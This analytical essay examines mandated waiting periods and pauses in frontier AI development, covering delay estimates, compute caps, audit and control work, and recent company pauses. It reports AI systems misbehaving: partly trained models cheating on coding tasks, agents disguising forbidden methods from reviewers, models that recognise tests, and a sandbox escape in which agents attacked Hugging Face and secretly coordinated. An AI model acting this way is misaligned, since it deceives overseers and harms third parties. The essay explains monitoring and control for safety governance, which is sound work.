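A company that stops for six weeks gives its safety staff six more weeks, but it may delay dangerous AI by much less. The delay depends on how much progress the company would have made in those weeks and how much of that progress it makes anyway. When Anthropic postponed a training run, staff got at least six more weeks for safety and security, but Lifland estimates that dangerous capabilities will arrive a median of only two or three days later, because research and development continued. He thinks his modelling slightly underestimates the delay.

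The total delay can also be longer than a single wait. A company that repeats a 14-day wait for every new model may end up a month or more behind where it would have been.

### Four waiting periods

The proposals for a waiting period vary in what they forbid as well as in how long they last.

| Proposal | Length of wait | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed law | 60 to 90 days at first | Using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models | Other uses, and research with older models |
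| Anthropic's trial | 14 days | Using a model that advances the frontier for capability research | Other uses, and research with older models |
| Fingerprint rule | 10 days at first, perhaps 90 later | All internal use of a new checkpoint except safety testing | Further training of the same model, research with models that have finished their wait, emergencies |
| Nine-month lag | About 9 months | AI research with any newer model | Other uses, and research with older models |

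The first is Amodei's suggestion for legislation, but Anthropic's voluntary version is much shorter. The Straits Times attributes the difference to pressure from investors and rivals, and reports that the company may add days over time.

Under annawang's fingerprint rule, the developer files a hash of the model's weights with the auditor. This short string of characters changes if anyone alters the weights, so the time waited counts only for those exact weights. The wait might have to grow as models become more capable, because they will have problems that short tests miss, such as in how swarms of agents behave or what a model does over a very long task. A developer that wrongly claims its model is too weak for the rule to apply would pay a penalty.

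The waiting period applies to one exact set of weights, so a developer that fixes a flaw on the ninth day has a new checkpoint and must start the wait again. This could be a serious problem if a harmful model were already causing damage and the developer had just trained a patched one to counter it. The auditor could therefore release one named checkpoint early, only to deal with that incident, and the standards body would then confirm or revoke the decision.

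The nine-month lag is the best guess of Lifland and colleagues. Between March and October 2026, OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on research tasks lasting two to four hours, so a nine-month lag starting in December would immediately take such a company back to roughly its March level. Success rose by an average of about 1.5 percentage points every two weeks over the same period, which suggests that a 14-day wait currently holds back little progress.

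All of these rules need someone to check compliance. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly all limits on AI research, even those that don't mention computing power, require audited accounts of how a company uses its computing power. Without them, the company could do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. He says he has medium confidence in these arguments.

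Delaying a model's public release may not slow research at all, and none of the four is mainly a delay of this kind. Anthropic began using its Claude Mythos model internally on 24 February 2026 and still had not released it to the public four months later, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*. The post argues that the AI that automates research will shape its successors' goals, so testing it only before public release is too late. Like Patel, it proposes that companies publicly release any model nearly able to automate AI research before using it for research. It acknowledges that releasing such a model also has a drawback, since other developers can then use it in their own research or distil it.

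### Three generations of models

Suppose each new model takes 360 units of research to build and, once finished, doubles the speed of research. A company has just finished a model that lets it do two units a day. Its next three models take 180, 90 and 45 days.

Suppose a company must wait 60 days before using each new model and works with the previous one in the meantime. In the first generation, it does one unit of work a day for 60 days, then two a day for the remaining 300 units, which takes another 150 days.

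| Generation | Without a wait | With a 60-day wait | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 180 days | 210 days | 30 days |
| Second | 90 days | 120 days | 30 days |
| Third | 45 days | 75 days | 30 days |
| Total | 315 days | 405 days | 90 days |

The waits total 180 days but cause a delay of only 90, because the older model does half the work the new one would have done. In general, if a new model multiplies research speed by g, and the wait ends before the next generation is finished, a wait of W days causes a delay of W × (1 − 1/g) days. The delay is half the wait when g is 2, but a 60-day wait causes only a 10-day delay if the new model is 20% faster than the last.

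The same 30-day loss matters more as the generations get shorter. It lengthens the first generation by 17% and the third by 67%. A fourth generation would take 22.5 days without the rule and 45 with it. By then the company finishes a new model before the previous one has completed its wait, so untested models start to queue.

Without any waiting, the generations shrink so quickly that any number of them would take no more than 360 days in total. Real research would hit other limits, such as the time experiments take, long before generations became that short. But the wait prevents this runaway acceleration in the calculation, because the company always works with a model that is at least 60 days old. Amodei calls his waiting period a "control rod", after the rods that slow the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor, and the comparison fits in this respect.

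A nine-month lag has a much larger effect. Taking nine months as 270 days, the three generations last 315, 180 and 135 days, for a total of 630 days, twice as long as with no rule.

Loopholes could shrink these delays. If the company can use a smaller upgrade that escapes the rule and makes research 1.5 times as fast as the last model did, each 60-day wait delays research by 15 days instead of 30. The definition of a covered model therefore matters nearly as much as the number of days. Amodei's wording covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", which leaves room for a series of modest upgrades. The fingerprint rule closes that gap by comparing each new model with the last one to complete its wait.

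The example also assumes that a better model speeds up everything. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli 2026) uses a formula from Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45, where labour includes work by AI. If a new model doubles labour but the company's computing power stays the same, progress becomes 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. A 60-day wait then delays progress by about 19 days.

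### The published estimates

Researchers have simulated the waiting periods with a more detailed model of AI progress. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) estimates when AI will reach milestones ranging from automating all coding to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which it defines as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Lifland used the group's modelling for two milestones. One is AI as good as the best human AI researchers, which would fully automate AI research and development. The other is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's latest model to estimate the delay to ASI.

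| Wait for each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Lifland's figures for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, which he calls generous. A law that passed later or exempted small upgrades would cause less delay. His 14-day figures assume that the wait stays in force throughout the takeoff, the period of rapid progress that he expects. They are also medians from wide distributions, so the true delay could easily be much shorter or longer.

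Most of the disagreement between the two sets of estimates disappears when they are compared at the same milestone. A company goes through more waiting periods before reaching superintelligence than before automating research, and the later ones come when each lost day would have brought more progress. Extending the three-generation example to five generations likewise increases the delay from a 60-day wait, from 90 days to 131.

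A longer wait delays superintelligence more in total, but less per day of waiting. In Gould and Bostock's figures, each day of a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 2.6 days, and each day of a 60-day wait by 2.1. This may be because 60-day waits start to overlap once a generation takes less than 60 days, as they do in the example. Over five generations, the total delay in the example is 35 days with the 14-day wait and 131 days with the 60-day wait. These totals are close to Gould and Bostock's results, but that doesn't confirm anything because the example's numbers are invented.

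Lifland's estimates and theirs don't confirm each other either, since both depend on the AI Futures Project's modelling. If that modelling exaggerates how much each new model speeds up research, both sets of estimates overstate the value of waiting. They are still more informative than multiplying the wait by the number of models. Häggström multiplied the 14-day wait by six, the number of further generations he assumed before Anthropic loses the ability to stop its AI, and got 84 days. He assumed, generously to Anthropic, that no progress happens during the waits. If each model instead doubles research speed and work continues with the previous model during each wait, his six waits add a delay of about 41 days.

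Gould and Bostock emphasise that these delays fall far short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September. A delay of 126 days is about a third of a year. If the delay kept growing at the rate between their two results, a company would need to wait roughly six months with every model to gain one year, and probably longer, because longer waits bring less delay per day. Lifland calls the 60-to-90-day period a good first step but recommends a longer one.

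These figures also apply only to developers that follow the rule. If Anthropic waits 14 days and OpenAI does not, Anthropic's models arrive later, but the first dangerous model may still come from OpenAI on the original date.

### Overhang

Postponing a pretraining run for six weeks gains little time because of overhang, the progress that builds up during a stop. Researchers can use those weeks to find better training methods and improve existing models. The postponed run then starts with whatever they have learned, and may produce a better model than the one the company would have trained in November. If a 42-day stop delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days, catch-up cancels about 94% of the stop.

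A stop that covers all capability research should cause a much longer delay, though the company would still catch up somewhat afterwards by using chips that arrived during the stop. As a rough estimate, suppose its computing power doubles every year and its labour doesn't change. By the formula Tadepalli uses, a four-month stop would then delay a milestone that was a year away by about three months, because the extra chips make up for about one month. If computing power grows fourfold each year, the delay is a little over two months.

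If the four-month stop begins when the milestone is only a month away, it delays the milestone by 3.9 months, even though the company has just as many new chips when it restarts. So little research remains that doing it faster saves hardly any time. Chip overhang is therefore a weaker objection to a complete stop at the threshold than to one a year earlier.

Progress on ideas is harder to model. During a stop, researchers can think, read, plan and learn from what rivals publish. But Tadepalli points out that without computing power they can't find out which of their ideas work. A stop that also halts small experiments should therefore leave a company with mostly untested ideas, many of them wrong. If the stop covers only the largest training runs, the company can keep testing its ideas and have the best ones ready when the stop ends.

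The fingerprint rule lets the next training run go ahead, partly to avoid this build-up, but finished models then accumulate instead. When a wait ends, the company can move all its research to a better model at once, and after a long wait that model could be much better than the one it replaces. This jump is less worrying if the company has used the wait to examine the new model.

wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that a stop would probably last longer than anyone intended. The post attributes the recent speed of AI progress largely to growing investment, which depends on momentum and market sentiment. A pause would therefore probably lead to an "AI winter", a long period of low funding, after which only the steady improvement of chips would carry the field forward. wolajacy sees this as a reason not to pause, because they think never building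 superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Someone who wants more time could see the same forecast as a reason to pause.

A delay of weeks seems unlikely to make funding collapse, and Anthropic's shares rose on the morning it announced one. A collapse is more plausible if a pause lasts years or has no end date. A four-month stop by every leading company might well frighten investors, and the resulting delay could then exceed four months.

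### Limiting research computing power

A limit on computing power slows research whichever model the company is using, while a short waiting period does nothing until the company finishes its next model. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies move computing power from capability research to customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year, far longer than the estimates for a 60-day wait. They still expect a year to be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put a more durable policy in place. Their example company starts with 64% of its computing power in capability research. By Greenblatt's formula, cutting that to 15% would immediately slow progress to about 52% of its previous rate, if labour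 stayed the same. Tadepalli also favours limits on research computing power, arguing that its growth explains much of Anthropic's recent acceleration and that AI accounts for less than half, compared with METR's estimate of 80%. elifland and romeo rate caps as about equal to lags or slightly better, and would ideally combine the immediate slowdown of a cap with the long-term benefits of a lag.

### Is delay the right measure?

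Someone who supports short waits could reply that the purpose of a wait is to check a model before it works on its successor, and that these estimates don't measure that benefit. On this view, if testers on the ninth day catch a model sabotaging research, the wait has been worthwhile even if superintelligence arrives on the same date as it would have without the wait.

The idea that a model needs checking before the company uses it predates the current proposals. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that internal use could itself pose unacceptable risks, and that even storing a powerful model's weights could be too dangerous because they could be stolen. It called for earlier tests of dangerous capabilities and for forecasts before training starts. The fingerprint rule explicitly sets a minimum period for safety testing, so its ten days are better judged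 by what testers can find in that time than by how long they delay superintelligence.

How long testers need to find a flaw depends on the flaw. Suppose they have a 5% chance each day of finding one kind of problem. They will find it within 14 days about half the time and within 60 days 95% of the time. If another problem appears only in long projects, and the daily chance of finding it is 0.5%, they have a 7% chance of finding it in 14 days, 26% in 60 and 36% in 90. These rates are invented, but they illustrate why annawang wants the wait to grow with the models. Extra days also help much less if the model recognises tests and behaves well throughout them.

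The reply works less well for Amodei's version, because he presents it as a speed limit. He says it would keep AI from "accelerating out of control", so it is fair to ask how much acceleration it would prevent.

Anthropic's 14-day trial is also a weaker safety check than its length suggests. The commitment doesn't itself require any particular test, and because staff can use the model for other work from the first day, a model disposed to tamper with the company's systems might be able to do so during the wait. The ten-day fingerprint rule is shorter but would prevent that use. But two weeks of ordinary work could reveal problems that formal tests miss, and mistakes there would do less harm than in research on the next model. *Beware delaying public deployment* similarly argues that it is better for companies to try new models in lower-stakes settings before using them for internal AI research.

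A more radical version of the reply is that safety can improve a great deal without any delay. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. The company can give safety research more power without delaying capabilities if it takes that power from customers, who then get worse service. Taking it from capability research would make capabilities arrive later.

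In Gan's main case, taking computing power from customers for safety work, with more taken early on, reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. When the initial chance is 25%, it falls to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research. But the model limits how long any capability can be delayed, so these results don't show that a long delay would be useless. They also depend on assumptions about how quickly extra computing power improves safety, which nobody has measured well.

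## What would be done in the months gained

In Gan's model, a company gets more safety research by giving it more computing power. A real pause would involve specific jobs, some of which fit into a few months much better than others. Four published plans describe the work. Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap has a long technical part, and Bowman's *Checklist* sets out what Anthropic would have to get right around the arrival of transformative AI. Marius Hobbhahn, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, wrote his plan for an imagined company that expects to build human-level AI by 2027 and refuses to delay by more than three months. Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* is about catching misaligned models and retraining them.

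### The jobs

| Job | Starting point | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure the weights | The new model and everyone with access to it | Cut access, look for weaknesses, repair them | A model that is hard to steal and can't copy itself elsewhere |
| Audit for hidden aims | The model, its earlier checkpoints and its training records | Test behaviour, read its reasoning, inspect its internal activity | Warning signs, or none that anyone can find |
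| Fix and retrain | A warning sign | Find the likely cause, return to an earlier checkpoint, train again | A new model to audit |
| Test dangerous abilities | The model without its usual restrictions | Measure the harm it could do, and have it attack the safeguards | An estimate of the damage it could do despite them |
| Prepare AI for safety research | A model that has passed its audits | Train and test it on work that is hard to check | AI whose research people have reason to trust |
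| Buy more time | AI labour and evidence of danger | Build verification tools, show officials the risks | A longer pause or an agreement with rivals |

Hobbhahn measures the security of a model's weights on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. Level 4 should withstand a state's routine attacks, and level 5 its highest-priority ones. He asks for at least level 4 and thinks companies probably can't do everything that level 5 requires within two or three years. Greenblatt, commenting on Bowman's checklist, called level 5 crucial by the time AI speeds up AI research more than fivefold. If both are right, a company will begin its pause with weights that a determined state could steal. Staff could still improve security quickly, for example by giving fewer people access to the weights and using the new model to find holes in the company's own systems.

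The main task would be to audit the model. Auditors put it in situations that might tempt it to misbehave, read its written reasoning, and look for traces of its aims in its internal activity (interpretability). Outsiders can take part before release, as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) did when it tested a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 and two older Anthropic models. In AISI's simulations, each model worked as a research assistant in an AI company and had chances to sabotage future systems. Anthropic doesn't think any single method will be reliable, but expects half a dozen good ones to catch potentially catastrophic misalignment in an early human-level system. To evade them all, a model would have to plan harm without leaving a trace in its reasoning or internal activity, and distinguish real opportunities from many fake ones.

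Auditors also need to know whether their methods would catch a model that was hiding something. Greenblatt and Larsen would test the methods on "misalignment analogies", AI systems that scheme, or do something like it, under controlled conditions. Greenblatt guesses, with low confidence, that half the value of this work would come from systems that began scheming more or less naturally, a third from looser analogies, and a sixth from systems that researchers had trained to act like schemers. Anthropic proposes a similar exercise in which one team builds a misaligned model designed to evade every test. If the team can't build a model that does so, that is only weak evidence of safety, because a model could be misaligned in many other ways.

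When an audit finds a problem, staff look for the cause, which may be as simple as a batch of badly labelled data. They then return to a checkpoint from before the problem appeared, change the training and audit the new version. Anthropic did this on a small scale with Claude 3.7. Partly trained copies of the model were cheating on coding tasks, and changes to the training stopped some of the cheating.

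In the meantime, the company has to work with a model it doesn't yet trust. Researchers call safeguards that should hold even if the model is trying to get around them "AI control". Control is easier to test than alignment, since testers only have to find out what the model could do if it tried. Greenblatt and Larsen most fear that a model will plant a backdoor in its successor. They rank sabotage of safety research, political influence, and escape below that. All of these become easier if a model can run unmonitored copies of itself on the company's own computers, so preventing that is an early priority.

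Getting trustworthy safety research out of AI is harder, because the most important work includes arguments about the behavior of much stronger systems, which people can't easily check. Greenblatt and Larsen would train and test models on problems whose answers people have or can get later. A model might try to rediscover unpublished safety research, or design a rocket without test flights, which engineers could then build to see whether it worked. They hope the skill would carry over to safety research. They admit that this is capability research, which could speed up the takeoff the company has paused to prepare for.

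AI could also help lengthen the pause. Greenblatt and Larsen suggest AI inspectors that could examine a rival's confidential records and report only a yes or no on whether the rival was keeping to an agreement. This is a good task for AI because people can check the result by having one team try to cheat and another try to catch it. Bowman's checklist includes preparing clear demonstrations of emerging dangers, which could persuade a government to act, but only if someone has already found something alarming to demonstrate.

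### What the plans leave out

All four plans focus on the first AI systems able to do serious safety research, which would then do much of the later work. The plans also combine several imperfect safeguards, because nobody expects a full theory of alignment in time. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent groups, since two of the plans come from Anthropic and the others from the same small field.

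Bowman's checklist is vague about the hardest step. Before AI becomes broadly superhuman, he wants developers to have "fully, perfectly solved" the core problems of alignment, or to have done something nearly as difficult. Greenblatt objected that Bowman named no concrete research likely to achieve this. He would rather developers stay at roughly human-level AI for years and let trustworthy systems work out what to do next. He also gave interpretability, in which Anthropic has invested heavily, less than a 10% chance of cutting risk to a tenth of what simpler methods would leave.

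Hobbhahn deliberately assumes that nobody will stop racing and that safety techniques won't improve dramatically. His plan relies first on monitoring models' written reasoning while people can still read it, and on control if they can't. The plan barely covers governments or what happens when another developer catches up. One commenter pointed out that DeepSeek released a model roughly comparable to OpenAI's o1 only nine weeks after o1 came out, and asked how safety research at the first company would stop the second from building something dangerous.

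Developers who use the bumpers approach largely give up on proving that a model is safe. Anthropic expects the approach to stop working once models are substantially superhuman, because they might get around the tests in ways no human tester could have thought of. It also works only if rivals and regulators allow developers as much time as the process takes, and a four-month buffer may be too short.

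Greenblatt and Larsen cover the most ground but give little detail on how to write a good test of alignment. If a method is visibly too slow, they would fall back on measures that people have good reason to trust in advance, such as keeping the model's reasoning readable. They acknowledge that their methods could also fail without anyone noticing.

### A schedule for four months

How many rounds of auditing and retraining fit into a pause depends on how long each round takes. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates for one round of testing and fixing. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, received access to OpenAI's model on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings on 30 October. With a separate layer of biological filters turned off, the model had rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6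 November, including one that refused every such request, and SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November. The round took 18 days, with 4 for the first tests, 7 for the fix and 7 for the second tests.

Retraining can be faster than that. In an experiment reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an AI agent greatly improved an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 in about 60 hours. Retraining could also be much slower if the company has to go back to an early checkpoint and repeat weeks of training.

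In an illustrative schedule for a four-month pause, or about 17 weeks, the company spends the first two weeks restricting access to the model and setting up the audits. It spends the last three on an outside audit of the final version and a decision about what to do next. That leaves 12 weeks for rounds of testing and retraining. Safety research and work on verification go on at the same time.

| Assumption | First tests | Fix | Second tests | Whole round | Rounds in 84 days |
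|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick retraining by an AI agent | 4 days | 3 days | 7 days | 14 days | 6 |
| SecureBio's and OpenAI's actual pace | 4 days | 7 days | 7 days | 18 days | 4 |
| Tests take three times as long | 12 days | 7 days | 21 days | 40 days | 2 |
| Retraining takes four weeks | 4 days | 28 days | 7 days | 39 days | 2 |
| Slow tests and slow retraining | 12 days | 28 days | 21 days | 61 days | 1 |

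The slower rows are probably more realistic for hidden aims. SecureBio was looking for a known problem, and anyone could see whether the model had refused. A model that sabotages research only during week-long projects takes weeks to test, however many people work on it.

To see how much the number of rounds matters, suppose that each attempt at retraining has a 20% chance of producing an aligned model, and that the company has six tests, each of which catches a misaligned model half the time and never rejects an aligned one. If the tests fail independently, a misaligned model has a 1/2^6, or 1.6%, chance of passing all six. Each round therefore has a 20% chance of yielding an aligned model that passes and a 1.3% chance (0.8 × 1.6%) of yielding a misaligned one that passes. The company has a 21% chance of getting a model through the tests in one round, 38% within two and 62% within four.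 About 6% of the models that pass will be misaligned.

With only two tests, a misaligned model passes a quarter of the time, and half of the models that pass are misaligned. The company would finish sooner but be much less safe. Six tests can also be little better than two if they share a weakness. A misaligned model that can recognise when people are testing it, for example, might pass most of them.

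Each round may also weaken the tests, since retraining can teach a model to avoid getting caught. Anthropic thinks it plausible that a full set of excellent tests would still work after thousands of rounds, but warns that with two or three tests, a handful of rounds could be enough for the process to go wrong. If every round fails in the same way, it advises changing plans and explaining as clearly as possible why alignment looks intractable. A company that reached that point in the third month would have little time left for another approach, but it would have strong evidence to show a government.

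### What AI can already fix

Whether four months can achieve more than this depends on how much of the work AI can do. Chen and colleagues have the best evidence so far. They chose ten well-known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip and submitted it for scoring. It could then see how the other agents' methods had scored and try again.

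The score measured how much of the room for improvement a method used up:

(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that went from 60% to 80% on a test had closed half the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed across three to five tests, so a method that left any one test unimproved scored zero overall. Separate checks rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

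The best-scoring method for each of the ten failures also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further trials still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But when the agents worked towards a single test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. They think it supports a division of labour in which people choose the tests, AI searches for methods, and people refine the promising ones. Agents that started from a human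 idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

The experiment with Opus 4.8 is closer to what a company would do in a pause, because the agent, Claude Sonnet 5, was slightly less capable than the model it was fixing. The agent tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set had about 2,400 examples and raised the model's score on an automated audit of all ten failures to 65%. The version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72%. Nobody has tested whether such gains survive a long period of further training on other tasks. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* calls the results "early positive signals".

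Monitors caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but in some it tried to disguise a forbidden method from the reviewer. None of the 39 attempts became a reported result. However, the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and a scheming model would try harder.

Other studies find fast progress where there is a score to improve. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on training a strong model with supervision from a weaker one, which resembles the problem people will face with superhuman AI. The agents closed 97% of the gap between their starting point and a model trained on correct answers in about 800 hours of combined work, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*. The work cost about $18,000. In a pilot described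 in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Claude Fable 5 to speed up a training script needed 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

### What AI can't yet judge

A company also has to decide which research to do and whether to believe the results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests part of this skill by asking models which of two safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field rated them from 1 to 5. Four of them rated each proposal, discussed it in pairs and then revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was highly confident and gave one proposal at least two points more than the other.

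Other researchers' scores agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and most of the others did no better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

These numbers are rough, since 92 pairs leave a margin of error of about ten percentage points for each model. Some of the failure also came from models focusing on how well each proposal answered its question, although Baig and colleagues had told both the models and the human judges not to. Fable 5 got 69% right when the two proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter right on the 18 pairs that answered the same one. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models improved by 17 points on those pairs. A developer could probably correct this bias fairly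 easily.

The human figure is harder to interpret. Before the discussions and the filtering, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely better than chance, so the 77% applies to unusually clear cases. In the forum discussion of *TASTE*, a commenter doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Before the discussions, the judges had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to good research, so a model's choices could differ from the judges' and still be right.

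AI does much better at a related task, choosing experiments to solve a fixed research problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models do this. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert's result with less than half the computing power and at about a thirtieth of the cost. By this measure, leading models have doubled their efficiency every three months since December 2025, though their final scores have risen no faster than before. Unlike in TASTE, every experiment returned a result, so models soon got feedback on a poor idea.

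### The hopeful reading and the doubtful one

Together, these studies suggest that a few months could be enough to greatly reduce failures that people can already describe and measure. They give much less reason to think that anyone, human or AI, could judge in that time whether a plan for much stronger AI is sound.

Someone hopeful could answer that the first kind of work helps with the second. Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that AI could do a huge amount of experimental work on the methods people use to evaluate research, including ways to detect scheming and to understand how training generalises. Better methods would make the harder work easier to check. A company at the threshold would also have better models than those that took these tests. Greenblatt and Larsen's pause begins only when a model is capable of taking over safety research, so a score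 of 60% today mostly shows that the threshold is still some way off. On this reading, the company only needs the four months to produce one roughly human-level system that it can trust with the rest of the work of aligning a superintelligence.

One reason for doubt is that the successful experiments were easy to repeat. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of methods because each took half an hour to train. They warn that more serious failures may appear only when agents work for days, so progress on alignment could fall behind progress on capability, where feedback is easier to get. Researchers also can't test for failures that nobody has thought of. Early evidence in Owen's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) suggests that AI can't yet automate even capability research. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on ordinary tasks from a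 research organisation's own work, and none met the standard for an employee.

The doubtful reading seems stronger for the handoff itself. More capable models will probably match expert judgement more often, but experts who agree with one another only 53% of the time can't do much to tell a wise model from a persuasive one. People can also read only so much. One person spending an hour on each of the 1,601 methods from Chen and colleagues' agents would need 40 working weeks, more than twice the length of the pause. The company could have other AI systems do the checking, as Chen and colleagues did, but it would then have to trust those systems too. The company also can't run the handoff 150 times and keep the best result.

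A company should design good tests before it pauses, because this takes people a long time, while AI needs only days to search for ways to pass them. The company could then spend most of the four months using the tests. Researchers could also practise judging safety plans now, on proposals that someone then carries out, to learn whose judgement is reliable.

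## Delays AI companies and governments have already taken

AI companies have some experience with delays, but none has stopped training for close to four months. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each held back training or a release several times, and the US government forced Anthropic to delay once. Most of what the public knows about these delays comes from the companies.

### Seven months before GPT-4

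OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 in August 2022 and released the model in March 2023. This was the longest delay, and it came before anyone was calling for a pause. During those months, OpenAI had outside experts attack the model and trained it to refuse dangerous requests. At launch, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor to answer requests for forbidden content. That figure compares two different models, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the extra months.

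OpenAI held back only GPT-4's public release, and only partly, because Microsoft put the model into its Bing chatbot in February 2023, about five weeks before OpenAI's own launch. OpenAI delayed the release for ordinary product testing, not because the model had crossed a threshold, yet the delay lasted longer than any of those in 2026.

### Mythos, and the government's first intervention

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, because the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their own software first. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos since February, so the restriction did not slow the company's research.

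The wait ended after about two months, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It was a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Dianne Penn, a product head at Anthropic, called the release "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence that month in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding them. So Anthropic seems to have had a good reason for the delay, but the review doesn't measure how much safer the chosen organisations became.

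Three days after the launch, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July, after 19 days (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). An executive order that June had called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. But OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at first at the government's request, and Lawfare concludes that the result works as a licensing system in practice.

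By early August officials had briefed some companies on the framework, but Axios reported that the companies still didn't know how long a review would take, who would see the models or what the government hoped to learn. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release details of the framework, so outsiders can't easily tell whether government review makes any model safer. The review may not cause much delay either. A company that would have tested its model for a month anyway loses no time, and giving reviewers access before release doesn't prevent the company from using the model internally.

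### The first training pauses

On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that a swarm of its agents was attacking Hugging Face and shut the swarm down. Thousands of agents had escaped their sandbox, the closed environment in which a company tests a model, and hundreds had joined the attack. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents had been leaving one another notes on a message board for months without the staff knowing.

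OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by immediately stopping frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of later training, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. Other research and product work continued.

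Engineers used the time to isolate the training environments, remove shared services that an agent might exploit, and extend monitoring, which had previously covered only the work OpenAI considered riskiest. In the new system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff can't rule it out as false within another 30 minutes, they are supposed to stop the run. The system uses about a fifth as much computing power as the models it monitors.

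OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, after it had ended. Some news reports, including ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), wrongly described the pause as still to come. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, however, while the company looked for evidence of alignment in smaller runs. Altman wrote that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards, but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime".

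A second, overlapping delay at OpenAI began on 7 August, when the company restricted work on Astra. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI's safety framework committed the company to slowing development of a model that might be at the "critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, and gave safety research priority in moving to the new environments.

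OpenAI began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra in early September, about four weeks after the restrictions began. Fortune (2026) reported that it was the first model the company had rated "critical". The rating still applied, so OpenAI must have decided that its safeguards were now good enough. This is the clearest case so far of a conditional pause. OpenAI wrote down the condition years in advance and acted on it, but it also decided for itself when it could continue.

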